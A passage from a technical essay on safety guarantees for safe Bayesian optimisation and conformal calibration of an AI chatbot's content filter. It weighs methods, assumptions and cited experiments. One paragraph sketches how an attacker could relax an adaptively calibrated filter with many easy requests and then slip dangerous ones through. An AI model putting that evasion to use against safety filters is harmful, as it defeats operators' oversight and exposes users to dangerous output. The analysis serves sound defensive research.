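Choosing a very large B does not solve the problem either. In step 4, a safe setting can help certify its neighbours only if its own lower bound is above the threshold. If the estimated performance there is 1 and the threshold is 0, σ has to be below 0.5 when β is 2, and below 0.05 when β is 20. Repeating a trial n times reduces σ by a factor of roughly √n, so a β ten times larger needs about a hundred times as many measurements. Each function in the experiments got 20 trials per run, a realistic number for a physical machine.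 If the lower bounds never rise above the threshold, the algorithm can only repeat settings already known to be safe.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) shows both errors on a single function with a norm of 5. SafeOpt did not find the best setting within the available trials when B = 25, and it ran unsafe trials when B = 1. It is also hard to say what a cautious guess would be. In the table above, two thirds of the runs fail to start at B = 20, which is only twice the true value. An engineer with no sense of the scale could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

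### A slope limit in place of the norm

Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm called LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation), which does without the norm. It still uses a Gaussian process to pick promising trials, but the process no longer has any say in what counts as safe. The engineer supplies the slope limit L and a bound E on the measurement noise. When a trial at x gives a measurement y, the algorithm adds every setting x′ for which

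y − E − L × (distance from x to x′) ≥ h

If L and E are right, the rule guarantees that every trial is safe. Noise can have raised the measurement by at most E, so the true performance at x is at least y − E. Performance can fall by at most L times the distance between x and x′, so the performance at x′ is at least the left-hand side of the rule, which is at least h. The first safe set contains only safe settings, and each round adds only safe ones, so every trial is safe. This guarantee is certain, whereas SafeOpt's holds only with high probability.

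For example, suppose the threshold is 0, the measurement is 1, E is 0.1 and L is 2. The algorithm then accepts settings up to 0.45 away from the measured one. As in the earlier speed example, an L that is too low lets the algorithm accept unsafe settings.

Since β no longer affects safety, engineers can tune it freely, even during a run. Fiedler and colleagues set it to 2. Over the same 100 functions, LoSBO had no violations, reached 90.9% of the best possible gain and failed to start in only 0.018% of runs. It did better than SafeOpt did when given the correct norm, because a low β made LoSBO explore optimistically while the separate safety rule kept that exploration safe. There is no proof that LoSBO will always find the best setting it could safely reach. The researchers suspect that it sometimes won't, though they saw no such case in their tests.

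They also doubled E in these experiments to avoid false alarms. If E equals the true noise bound, the algorithm may try a setting whose performance is just above the threshold, and noise may then push the measurement below it. An operator who saw that reading might stop the machine unnecessarily.

However, the absence of violations is little evidence that engineers could use LoSBO safely, because they would have to find L for a real machine. Fiedler and colleagues instead calculated L from each function itself and added 10%, so the proof already ruled out violations. When they tested LoSBO with wrong assumptions, they changed the kernel, which does not affect its safety, and left L correct.

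A slope limit is easier to think about than a norm because it is the most that performance can change when a setting changes by one unit, and engineers often have a feeling for that. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe suggest deriving it from physics or from a detailed simulation. In *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) add sensitivity analysis as an option and report that one team has used LoSBO's approach to tune the steering control of a car. But they warn that finding a valid L is "not trivial" in practice.

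Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) object in *PACSBO* that the slope limit and the noise bound are both usually unknown. Methods exist for estimating a slope limit from data, but Fiedler and colleagues themselves rule them out for this purpose, because these methods need measurements that would already have to be safe. A slope limit taken from a simulator can be wrong if the simulator is inaccurate.

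Slopes measured at safe settings can also be a very poor guide to slopes at the edge of safety. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues give the example of a system whose distance from its target is multiplied by a number *a* at each step. If the distance starts at 1 and a trial lasts 100,000 steps, the final distance is about 0.00005 when *a* is 0.9999 and about 22,000 when *a* is 1.0001. The average slope of the final distance between these two values of *a* is about 110 million, but the slope at 0.9999 is below 5. An engineer who measured the slope there would have no sign of how steep it becomes, and setting L to 110 million would allow practically no exploration.

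The slope in this example depends heavily on the length of the trial. In a 1,000-step trial, the average slope between the same two values is only about 1,000. So engineers may be able to make a slope limit more usable by choosing a different measure of performance, as long as it still detects the harm they want to avoid.

A slope limit seems the better assumption when physics supplies one, since an expert can at least check it. If nobody understands the system well enough to set that limit, LoSBO depends on two unknown numbers instead of one.

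### Estimating the norm from measurements

Other methods keep the norm and estimate it from the trials, but any finite set of measurements gives only a lower limit on the norm. In the earlier example, two values at similar settings showed that the norm was at least 4.5, but f could have a narrow spike between those settings and a norm of 1,000. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) describes this as a well-known general limitation. An upper limit therefore needs a further assumption, and the methods differ mainly in which one they make.

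PACSBO generates many random functions that fit the measurements so far and calculates the norm of each. A neural network, trained on artificial functions with known norms, proposes a value for B. The algorithm accepts this value if it is at least the average norm of the random functions plus an allowance for sampling error. Otherwise, it generates more functions, which shrinks the allowance, and if the value is still too low, it multiplies B by a user-chosen safety factor. In a test on functions with a true norm of 1, the smallest acceptable B was 5.71 with 5 measurements, 2.96 with 20 and 1.71 with 50, so the method became less conservative as data accumulated.

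PACSBO assumes that the true norm is no larger than the expected norm of the random functions. Whether this holds depends on how rough those functions are, which the user controls by choosing the range of their random coefficients, so this range becomes a new conservatism parameter. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail, especially if the true norm is very large, the measurements are few and the range is too small. When they tried a range that was much too small on a function with a norm of 2, PACSBO still made no unsafe trials, while SafeOpt with B = 0.4 did. The neural network's estimate was apparently good enough, but the statistical guarantee was no longer meaningful. They left a proof of safety for the whole algorithm to later work.

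Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues supply such a proof by assuming instead that the true norm and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. If that is right, the true norm is unlikely to exceed nearly all the simulated ones, so the algorithm can set B to one of the largest simulated norms. With 1,000 random functions and the paper's settings, it can discard more than 70 of the largest norms and still meet its target.

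That target is fairly loose. The settings allow a 10% chance of underestimating the norm and a 1% chance that the bounds fail for other reasons, so the guaranteed probability of a run without violations is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. That figure holds only with 99% confidence, because the random functions might be unrepresentative by chance. Stricter settings need more random functions or a larger B.

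In a test on 200 functions, the method underestimated the norm twice, well within the permitted 10%. But the researchers had built the test functions much as the algorithm builds its random ones, by adding up kernels with random weights at random places. The result is good evidence that the method works when its assumption is roughly true, but it can't show that the assumption is true of a real machine. The trials on a physical pendulum are more informative about real machines. The method tuned the pendulum's balancing controller over 30 rounds without a violation, though one device is a small sample.

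The assumption also changes what the guarantee means. SafeOpt's guarantee holds for every function f whose norm is within B, and its probability covers only the measurement noise. The newer probability also covers the choice of f, so the machine is assumed to come from the same distribution as the simulated functions. Tokmak and colleagues concede that this is essentially a Bayesian prior, an opinion about which functions are likely. They reply that choosing a fixed B also expresses a prior opinion, and that their estimate can at least improve with data. This is a fair point about usefulness, but the theorem does not protect an engineer whose machine is unlike the simulated functions.

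Wenzel and colleagues avoid this assumption and obtain far more accurate estimates. Their method measures f on increasingly fine grids, fits the smoothest possible function to each set of measurements, and records how the norm of the fitted function rises. Recent theorems describe how fast this norm should approach its final value, which lets the method extrapolate to it. For f(x) = x² and one common kernel, the method gave an estimate of 1.59172 and an upper bound of 1.59188, when the true norm was 1.59164.

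The theory is exact only for infinitely fine grids, and Wenzel and colleagues accept that any real use is partly heuristic. In one of their examples, sin(2πx), the estimated upper bound was 4.49873, slightly below the true norm of 4.49880, so the estimate is not a guaranteed bound.

A larger limitation for safe exploration is that the method needs noise-free measurements that densely cover the whole range, and every measurement must already be safe. The function must also be somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. The tests used up to 513 points for functions of one variable and 6,561 for functions of two. An engineer who could safely measure a machine at 6,561 settings could pick the best one from the measurements and would not need SafeOpt.

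The method is useful when the unknown function is a computer program. Wenzel and colleagues applied it to a chemical reactor controller that must solve a difficult optimisation problem at every step. They wanted to replace the controller with a fast approximation and bound the approximation's error. Running the slow controller on a computer harms nobody, so they could sample it as densely as they liked. They estimated its norm at about 46, and the resulting error bound held at every point of a 100 by 100 grid. This approach avoids the circularity because the calibration data do not come from deployment.

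Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, do not use the norm. They argue that existing estimators of norms and slope limits are either heuristic or do not cover the worst case. In their method, the user describes a distribution of possible functions, which may include functions with sudden jumps. The algorithm draws many functions from this distribution, adjusts them to fit the measurements, and uses the highest and lowest values at each setting as its bounds. It tuned a real pendulum over 20 rounds without a violation.

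This method needs no smoothness constant, but the user has to believe that the real f is distributed like the simulated functions, before the first trial and each time those functions are adjusted to the data. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on this modelling choice. The method covers the worst case no better than the estimators they criticise. Its advantage is that an engineer can look at a few simulated functions and judge whether the machine might behave like them, which is hard to do with a norm.

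### Current practice

These proposals have not yet changed what most engineers do. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies that used Bayesian optimisation on real hardware. In their review, published in September 2026, they report that most practical applications of safe Bayesian optimisation still set β to a constant such as 2 or 3. Many also fix the kernel's settings in advance, although it is often unclear how to choose them for an unknown function, and one team traced violations to a wrong choice. The reviewers judge that a constant β often invalidates the theoretical guarantee but may still make the algorithm usefully cautious.

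The successful applications to drones, walking robots and pendulums support that judgement, but they are weak evidence that a constant β is safe. When Fiedler and colleagues used β = 2, an average of 3.95% of runs contained a violation. At that rate, if ten teams each ran the algorithm once on a different machine, there would be about a two-in-three chance that none of them saw a violation.

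## Conformal calibration before deployment

If a system will keep handling the same kind of case, its operator can use a conformal method instead of a smoothness bound. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing these methods in the late 1990s. The simplest version is split conformal prediction, which calibrates a trained model on cases held out from training, without changing the model.

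If the operator of the content filter wants it to miss at most 5% of harmful drafts, they can collect 19 harmful drafts, score them, and set the threshold at the lowest score. The filter then blocks any draft that scores at or above the threshold. If a 20th harmful draft is exchangeable with the others, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 20. The filter misses it only if it scores lowest, so the chance of a miss is 1 in 20, or 5%.

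This works no matter how poor the filter is, but a poor filter will give some harmful drafts very low scores, so the threshold will also be low and the filter will block many harmless answers. *Beyond Red-Teaming* sets its "pessimistic" threshold the same way. Calibrated on 100 harmful texts, that threshold would miss at most 1 in 101 future harmful texts on average, provided they were exchangeable with the original 100.

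### The rule and its arithmetic

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method from yes-or-no failures to graded losses, such as the share of a tumour that an image-analysis program overlooks. The operator picks the least cautious threshold for which

(sum of the losses on the *n* calibration cases + B) / (*n* + 1) ≤ risk tolerance

Here B is the largest loss a single case can cause. The operator doesn't know the loss from the future case, so they assume it is B.

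For yes-or-no failures, B is 1. At a tolerance of 5%, the operator can allow 4 failures in 99 cases, because (4 + 1) / 100 is 5%. With 19 cases, the operator can allow none. With 18, even a threshold without failures gives 1/19, or 5.3%, so no threshold qualifies. The rule then falls back on the most cautious threshold, so the guarantee still holds but the filter blocks everything.

| Risk tolerance | Fewest cases that can certify a threshold, all without failures | Failures allowed among 9,999 cases |
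|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 499 |
| 1% | 99 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 million | 99,999,999 | no threshold qualifies |

The last row is roughly the rate that would keep the chance of any violation in a million requests below 1%.

An operator who tolerates one harmful answer per 1,000 requests can calibrate on ordinary requests, and needs at least 999 of them. Calibrating on harmful drafts instead can take fewer examples, but the operator must know what share of drafts will be harmful in deployment. In the earlier example, 5% of the open chatbot's drafts are harmful, so it could miss 2% of them and stay within the tolerance, and 49 harmful drafts are enough to certify that miss rate.

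The proof of the rule compares the real operator with an imaginary one who also knows the future case's loss. The imaginary operator picks the least cautious threshold at which all *n* + 1 losses average no more than the tolerance. Under exchangeability, the future case is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1, so its expected loss is that average. The real operator has to assume the future loss is B, so their threshold is at least as cautious. A more cautious threshold can't increase the loss, so the real operator's expected loss is within the tolerance too.

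That last step is the monotonicity condition, which requires that more caution never increase the loss in any case. A loss that counts only missed harmful drafts satisfies it, since lowering the threshold never releases a draft that the filter was already blocking. A loss that also counted wrongly blocked answers would not, because more caution could block the answer to a first-aid question, and the person who asked may come to harm without it.

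Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without monotonicity, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to B. Aldirawi, Li and Guo explain how in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026). If every setting except the most cautious one fails too often, each bad setting still has a small chance of looking good on the calibration cases. The rule takes the first setting that looks good, so with enough settings, it almost always takes a bad one.

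They also prove a limit on how far the average loss can exceed the tolerance, and this limit shrinks as calibration cases are added. With 100 candidate thresholds, 10,000 independent cases and a largest loss of 1, the excess is at most 1.8 percentage points. That may be acceptable at a tolerance of 20%. At a tolerance of 0.1%, more than three million cases would be needed just to limit the excess to the size of the tolerance. Another remedy is to assign each threshold the worst loss at that threshold or any more cautious one. This restores the original guarantee, but it is very conservative unless the loss is nearly monotone. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the underlying requirement is stability, meaning that the chosen threshold depends little on any one case, and that monotonicity is one way to get it.

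### What the guarantee averages over

The guarantee is an average over the calibration cases the operator might have collected and the future cases that might arrive. But an operator has only one calibration set, which may be an unlucky one. With 19 harmful drafts, the true miss rate will be above 10% if all 19 score above the lowest tenth of harmful drafts, which has a probability of 0.9 to the power 19, or 13.5%. About one operator in seven would therefore get more than twice the tolerated rate and could not tell from the 19 scores. With 99 drafts and 4 failures, the chance falls to about 2.5%.

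Angelopoulos and colleagues' own tests show both the accuracy of the average and the spread around it. They repeatedly split a collection of gut images at random, calibrated a polyp detector on 1,000 of them at a tolerance of 10%, and measured the share of polyp pixels that it overlooked in the other 781. Over 1,000 splits the mean was 9.87%, and their theory puts it within 0.2 percentage points of the tolerance. The standard deviation was 1.14 points, however, so the measured figure was probably above 10% in over 40% of the splits. (Some of this spread comes from the limited number of test images.)

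An operator who wants assurance about one calibration set can use a high-probability guarantee instead. To be 95% confident that the true miss rate is at most 5%, the operator needs 59 harmful drafts without a failure, rather than 19.

The miss rate is also an average over users. Suppose that 90% of harmful drafts are in English and the filter misses 1% of those, while 10% are in Spanish and it misses 41%. The overall miss rate is 5%, as promised, but Spanish speakers are much less protected. The operator can calibrate separately for each language, but then needs at least 19 cases per group and has to identify the groups in advance. No method can protect every individual input in this way. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) cites proofs that a method that did so for all distributions would need prediction intervals of infinite average length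 wherever inputs vary continuously. For a filter, the equivalent would be to block everything.

Conformal calibration works worst for rare disasters, because a yes-or-no loss counts help with a pathogen the same as an insult. The operator could instead use a graded loss that counts an insult as 1 and help with a pathogen as 100,000. But the maximum loss B would then be 100,000, and the operator would need about 100 million calibration requests to keep the average loss per request within 0.001.

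### Reweighting the calibration cases

All of this assumes exchangeability, which can fail even when people try hard to preserve it. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) calibrated a classifier on original images from the image-recognition benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so that it would give a set of possible labels containing the right one. They then tested it on new test sets that other researchers had built by carefully following the benchmarks' original procedures. The set left out the right label 12% of the time instead of 5% for CIFAR-10, and 20% instead of 10% for ImageNet.

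Tibshirani and colleagues correct for shift by giving more weight to the calibration cases that resemble deployment. The weight *w* of a case is the likelihood ratio, which is how common such an input is in deployment divided by how common it is among the calibration cases. In the general form that Angelopoulos and colleagues give, the rule becomes

(sum of *w* × loss + *w*(new) × B) / (sum of *w* + *w*(new)) ≤ risk tolerance

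Suppose that 90 of 100 harmful calibration drafts are in English and 10 in Spanish, but the two languages will be equally common in deployment. English drafts get a weight *w* of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and Spanish drafts 0.5/0.1, or 5. At a tolerance of 5%, the unweighted rule would allow 4 failures in total, regardless of language. The weighted rule sets the threshold for a new English draft so that at most 8 English drafts and no Spanish ones fail. For a new Spanish draft, it allows no failures. Weighting also reduces the effective sample size from 100 to about 36, by the common formula (sum of *w*)² / (sum of *w*²).

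Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They shifted the test data artificially and aimed for intervals that would contain the true value 90% of the time. Ordinary conformal intervals contained it 82.2% of the time, and weighted ones 90.8%. The weighted results varied more from one random split to another, entirely because the effective sample was smaller.

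As with the unweighted rule, this guarantee holds only on average. According to *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), a guarantee for one particular calibration set requires a stricter level, which can make the rule much more conservative. In one of the paper's examples, a group of inputs is about 21 times as common in deployment as in calibration, and bounds that depend on the largest weight are as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller.

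The operator must now also know the likelihood ratio. In the wing experiment, Tibshirani and colleagues also estimated it by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from shifted ones, and this worked as well as using the true ratio, with 91.0% coverage. Training the classifier requires inputs from deployment but no outcomes. This reduces the circularity somewhat, because an operator may be able to record what people ask a human helpdesk before any chatbot answers them. However, a service with no users yet has no such record, and people may ask a chatbot different things than they ask a human.

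The wing data had only five input variables, but prompts can differ in many more ways. Cauchois and colleagues think the ratio is probably impossible to estimate when there are many variables. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest a workaround when the whole shift comes from one simple variable, such as a patient's sex, because the operator then needs the ratio only for that variable.

Two further assumptions are harder to check. The first is that the same input leads to the same outcomes, with the same probabilities, in calibration and deployment. Unlabelled inputs can't confirm this. The second is that every kind of input that occurs in deployment had some chance of occurring in the calibration data. If no calibration draft could have been in Spanish, the Spanish weight would be infinite, and the operator would have no calibration data for Spanish drafts, just as the engineers had no data for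 speeds above 1.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies the same method to label shift, in which the share of harmful cases changes but harmful cases look the same as before. The homework service and the open chatbot differed in this way. The only unknown is then the share of harmful drafts in deployment, which is far simpler than a ratio for every possible prompt but still depends on the deployment.

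If only the system's own policy changes, as in the method of Prinster and colleagues, the operator knows the ratio exactly. The threshold can also cause shift, for instance when a bank's lending rule changes how applicants behave. For this case, *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) requires a bound on how strongly the threshold affects the data.

### Allowing for an unknown shift

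*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) bounds how much an uncorrected shift can raise the error rate. The size of the shift is measured by the total variation distance *d*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the calibration and future distributions give to the same event. If the cases are independent, the error rate is at most the tolerance plus 2*d*.

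The bound is reassuring when the tolerance is loose. If *d* is 1%, a tolerance of 5% becomes at worst 7%. But a tolerance of 0.1% becomes at worst 2.1%, which is 21 times as much harm, and Barber and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of an additive bound. To keep the error rate within even twice the 0.1% tolerance, the operator would have to know that *d* is at most 0.05%, and checking that would take thousands of harmful drafts from the deployment. Only the scores matter, so two sets of drafts can differ greatly in wording and still have a small *d*. But the operator still needs harmful drafts from the deployment to compare their scores.

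Barber and colleagues also let the operator give more weight to the calibration cases that seem most trustworthy, such as recent ones. They tested this on two and a half years of Australian electricity data, with a coverage target of 90%. Ordinary conformal intervals contained the true value 85.2% of the time, but 89.9% when the data were shuffled into random order, so drift over time caused the shortfall. Weighting recent cases more heavily raised coverage to 89.0% on the unshuffled data, but this requires a steady supply of recent outcomes.

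They argue that a rough idea of the likely shift is enough to choose good weights. That is fair, but a numerical guarantee still requires a value for *d*. They also concede that if future cases are nothing like past ones, no method can guarantee anything without further assumptions.

Cauchois and colleagues build the allowance into the threshold. The operator chooses a radius, and the method finds a threshold that meets the tolerance for every distribution within that distance of the calibration data. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) gives a formula in which coverage falls by the radius when distance is measured in total variation. There is no factor of 2 here because all the calibration cases come from one distribution. To stay within 5% under any shift of up to 2%, the operator therefore calibrates to 3%, which takes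 at least 33 cases instead of 19. At a tolerance of 0.1%, an operator who chooses a radius of 0.1% or more must block everything.

The radius is now the conservatism parameter, and Cauchois and colleagues suggest setting it from variation within the calibration data. Their algorithm slices the data in many random directions, finds the large slices where the model does worst, and picks a radius big enough to maintain coverage on most of them. They reason that future data might well shift as much as the existing data vary. On the new image datasets, this gave better coverage than ordinary calibration without making the label sets much larger.

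The researchers call the procedure well motivated but still heuristic, and they describe the right level of robustness as perhaps the most glaring open question. For a content filter, the method would probably help if the kinds of difficult prompts the operator had already collected became more common in deployment. The method can't measure how far a jailbreak that hasn't been invented yet would move the scores.

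### Certifying against written conditions

An operator can also list the conditions a system has to handle and certify it for those. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) does this for industrial plant controllers and tests them on a simulated paper mill and a standard simulation of a chemical plant. Its "deployment contract" specifies how often the controller will face various levels of sensor noise, delay and drift, with 70% ordinary conditions and 30% stress. It also sets the highest acceptable failure probability at 5% and names a conventional controller to fall back on.

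To certify a new policy, the method searches the simulator for conditions in which the policy fails. A neural network uses the results to estimate *p*, the risk that the policy breaks the 5% limit under the contract. Conformal calibration on about 500 other policies sets a safety margin, *q*, based on how much the network underestimated the risk of the unsafe ones. The method deploys the policy if *p* + *q* is at most 5%, rejects it if *p* alone is above 5%, and otherwise abstains and leaves the conventional controller running.

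The theorem limits the chance that a new policy is both unsafe and deployed to 10%, if the policy is exchangeable with the 500. An operator who trains many policies and submits the best one breaks this assumption. The theorem also does not limit the share of deployed policies that are unsafe. If the method deployed a fifth of all policies, half of the deployed policies could be unsafe and the theorem would still hold.

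In simulations where conditions matched the contract, 4.4% of the deployed policies failed, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. The failure rate rose to 7.2% when conditions differed from the contract by 10%, and to 19.4% when they differed by 30%. Jang and colleagues say their guarantees hold only relative to the contract and the simulator. They recommend checking the simulator against the real plant and running the new controller in "shadow mode".

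A written contract does let plant staff measure noise and delays and switch to the conventional controller when these leave the range it covers. A chatbot's operator can similarly turn away requests in untested languages, but may not notice when users find a new way to phrase a dangerous request. Regular recalibration reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%, though on a real plant the recalibration data would have to come from deployment.

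## Recalibrating while the system operates

An operator can also accept the circularity, deploy the system with a provisional threshold and correct the threshold as errors come in. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a simple way to do this. Their method starts from ordinary conformal calibration, in which the operator of the content filter sets the threshold so that a chosen share of the harmful calibration drafts would get past it. That share is the level, and the method adjusts it after every round:

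next level = current level + step size × (target error rate − observed error)

For the filter, a round is one harmful draft, and the observed error is 1 if the filter misses the draft and 0 if it catches it. Suppose the target and the starting level are 0.1 and the step size is 0.05. A miss lowers the level by 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, which lowers the threshold and makes the filter more cautious. A catch raises the level by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. Nine catches therefore cancel one miss, and the level holds steady when the filter misses one harmful draft in ten.

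### A bound for any sequence of data

If *a* is the starting level and *g* the step size, the average error after T rounds satisfies

|average error − target| ≤ (max(*a*, 1 − *a*) + *g*) / (*g* × T)

The proof relies on the level staying between −0.05 and 1.05. If the level falls below 0, the filter blocks everything, so it can't miss a harmful draft, and the level rises again. If the level goes above 1, the filter blocks nothing, so the next harmful draft gets through and the level falls. Each step is smaller than 0.05, so the level can't go further than that below 0 or above 1. After T rounds, the level has changed by a total of 0.05 × (0.1 × T − number of errors). Since this total is limited, the number of errors has to stay close to 0.1 × T.

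This argument does not depend on where the drafts come from. They may drift over time, or an attacker may choose each one after studying the filter.

With the numbers above, the gap is at most 19/T. After 1,000 rounds this bound is 0.019, so the average error rate lies between 8.1% and 11.9%. After 100 rounds it is 0.19, which would allow an error rate of 29%. The actual maximum is lower, because most of the 19 comes from the possibility of too few errors. The level starts only 0.15 above its lowest possible value, so by the same proof there can be at most 0.15 / 0.05 = 3 errors more than the target, or 13 errors in the first 100 rounds.

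However, those extra errors can all come at the start. If the filter misses the first three harmful drafts, its error rate so far is 100%. By then the level has fallen from 0.1 to −0.035, so the filter blocks everything for the next seven rounds.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on share prices, using a step size of 0.005. Each day they predicted a range for the next day's volatility that should contain the true value 90% of the time. They tested 12 stocks and show results for four on which a fixed level clearly failed. The adaptive method stayed close to 90% on these four over two-year windows, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, and it also did well on the other eight. In a second test they predicted county vote totals in the 2020 US presidential election, with counties reporting from east to west. The adaptive method avoided the drops well below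 90% that occurred with a fixed level whenever the count reached a new time zone.

These tests gave the method ideal feedback, because exchanges publish prices every day and counties publish their totals regardless of what anyone predicted. Prediction errors also caused no harm.

### What a long-run average allows

The method corrects the level only after an error, so it can't prevent the first one. The average can therefore end up exactly on target even if there is a disaster on the first day. To cap the harm in the early rounds, an operator has to limit exposure, for example through a staged rollout.

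Errors can also cluster later, because the method relaxes the filter when nothing goes wrong. After 181 catches in a row, the level reaches 1.005 and the filter blocks nothing. An attacker who understood this could send a long series of crude requests that the filter catches easily, then send dangerous ones. Up to 23 of the dangerous requests could get through in a row before the filter blocked everything again, and the average over the whole episode would still satisfy the bound.

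El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, warn that an overall average can hide such clusters, so they also report the worst deviation from the target in any window of 100 or 250 rounds. This is a useful check on past performance, but their theory does not guarantee a limit on that deviation in advance.

Gibbs and Candès also have a result about single rounds, but it needs the stronger assumptions that conditions follow a stable random process and that the method has run long enough to settle down. Even if conditions never change and the calibration scores fit them perfectly, a step size of 0.05 allows the error probability in a given round to differ from the target by about 16 percentage points (root mean square). A step size of 0.005 reduces this to 5 points but raises the number of possible extra errors at the start from 3 to 21.

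The best step size depends on how quickly the right level changes, which also depends on the deployment. But a bad step size is less serious than a bad smoothness bound in SafeOpt, because the long-run average converges for any positive step size.

### Late, missing and false feedback

The update requires a record of whether the filter made an error. For the content filter, somebody has to recognise the harmful drafts that the filter rated as harmless and let through. Suppose reviewers overlook half of these misses and record them as catches. The method will then bring the recorded error rate to 10% and the true one to 20%. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, warn that feedback corrupted by noise, communication failures or deliberate manipulation can severely degrade calibration. They propose two corrections, one of which filters out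 implausible feedback. Manipulation is a realistic worry for a safety filter, because people who benefit from a loose filter have no reason to report its misses.

Feedback may also be late. Gibbs and Candès left delays as an open problem, and several papers from 2026 address it. El Halabi and Brandt consider outcomes that arrive τ rounds after the prediction. The method then behaves like τ copies of itself that take turns, each learning only from its own errors. With the numbers used above, the bound becomes 19τ/T. If τ is 10, the gap after 1,000 rounds can reach 0.19 instead of 0.019. The filter could also miss the first 30 harmful drafts, since each of the ten copies can miss its first three.

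An operator can reduce this cost by keeping a single threshold and updating it whenever any result comes in. For that version, Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, give a bound in which the longest delay is added rather than multiplied. With scores between 0 and 1 and a step size of 0.05, it is (20 + *d* + 1)/T for delays of up to *d* rounds, or 30/T when *d* is 9. (The step size here moves the threshold itself rather than the level, so the two bounds are not strictly comparable.)

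Wang and Simeone focus mainly on operators who can't follow up every case, such as a hospital that can monitor only so many patients at once. Their method picks cases to follow at random and gives each result extra weight to account for the cases it did not follow. If the operator can track K cases at a time, the gap shrinks roughly as (longest delay / T) to the power K/(K + 1). With one case at a time, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T. But the capacity needed to match full tracking grows only with the logarithm of (T / longest delay), so a modest follow-up programme may be enough for a long-run average.

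Recalibration is hardest when the operator never learns whether the system's own decisions were right. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, give the example of a language-model safety monitor in which a lightweight program classifies most inputs and a human or a stronger model classifies the rest. The operator learns the right answer only for the inputs that the lightweight program did not handle.

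Skalse and colleagues send a random share of inputs to the reviewer. For each of these, they work out how every candidate threshold would have done, and then favour the thresholds with the best estimated record. Over T inputs, they review a share of T to the power −1/3, which is 1% when T is a million. They measure coverage, the share of all inputs for which the program's set of possible labels contains the right one. With 100 candidate thresholds and a million inputs, their theorem implies that expected coverage is at most 5.3 percentage points below a level that the operator sets. Over 1,000 inputs, the method reviews 10% and the possible shortfall is 53 points, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing at the start.

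Skalse and colleagues also prove that choosing more cleverly which inputs to review can't improve the worst case. Unlike the original method, their guarantee requires the sequence of inputs to be fixed in advance. Those inputs can be as difficult as an attacker can make them, and they tested the method on safety prompts rewritten to be adversarial. But the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who watches which prompts get through and adapts the next one.

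### Safe optimisation with a budget of violations

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, apply the same kind of correction to machine tuning. Their algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, sets SafeOpt's multiplier β from a running score instead of a norm bound:

next score = current score + update rate × (observed violation − internal target)

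The observed violation is 1 after an unsafe trial and 0 after a safe one. The algorithm then turns the score into β. A score of 0 gives a β of 0, and a score of 0.95 gives 1.96. At a score of 1 or more, β is infinite, and the algorithm may use only the settings the engineer knew to be safe at the start. This restriction makes further violations impossible, just as blocking everything does for the filter.

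The internal target is slightly stricter than the declared risk tolerance, to make up for errors made before the score has adjusted. With 50 trials, a tolerance of 30%, an update rate of 2 and a starting score of 0, the internal target is 27.6%. If the measurements are exact, the run will contain at most 15 violations, whatever the machine is like. For this guarantee, the engineer needs only a safe starting point, not a norm, slope limit or correct kernel.

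When measurements are noisy, the engineer also needs a bound on how often the noise is large. The algorithm counts a trial as a violation unless the reading exceeds the safety limit by more than a set buffer. For 25 trials and 90% confidence, the buffer must be large enough that noise exceeds it in at most 0.42% of trials.

The engineer gives up the chance of a run with no violations. If the tolerance allows only one violation in the whole run, the internal target is negative, so the score rises even after safe trials until only the starting settings remain.

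Zhang and colleagues first compared the two algorithms on artificial functions. When SafeOpt had the right kernel and a large enough norm bound, it caused no violations and reached about 83% of the best possible performance in 20 trials. SAFE-BOCP, with a tolerance of 10%, reached 84.5%, so accepting some violations improved performance very little when SafeOpt's assumptions were correct.

The results differed when the kernel assumed too smooth a function. In runs of 50 trials with a tolerated violation rate of 30%, SAFE-BOCP stayed within that rate throughout and reached 97.5% of the best performance by the 20th trial. SafeOpt, which is meant to have no violations, had a violation rate above 30% for much of the run and levelled off at 94.5% of the best performance.

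They also tested film recommendations, counting a recommendation as a violation if the user rated the film below 4 out of 5. With a guessed norm bound of 3, SafeOpt made some of these bad recommendations, while SAFE-BOCP kept violations within every tolerance they tried. In a simulated chemical reactor, SAFE-BOCP met its target at every noise level. SafeOpt met it only when the noise was large, because noisy data made the algorithm more cautious.

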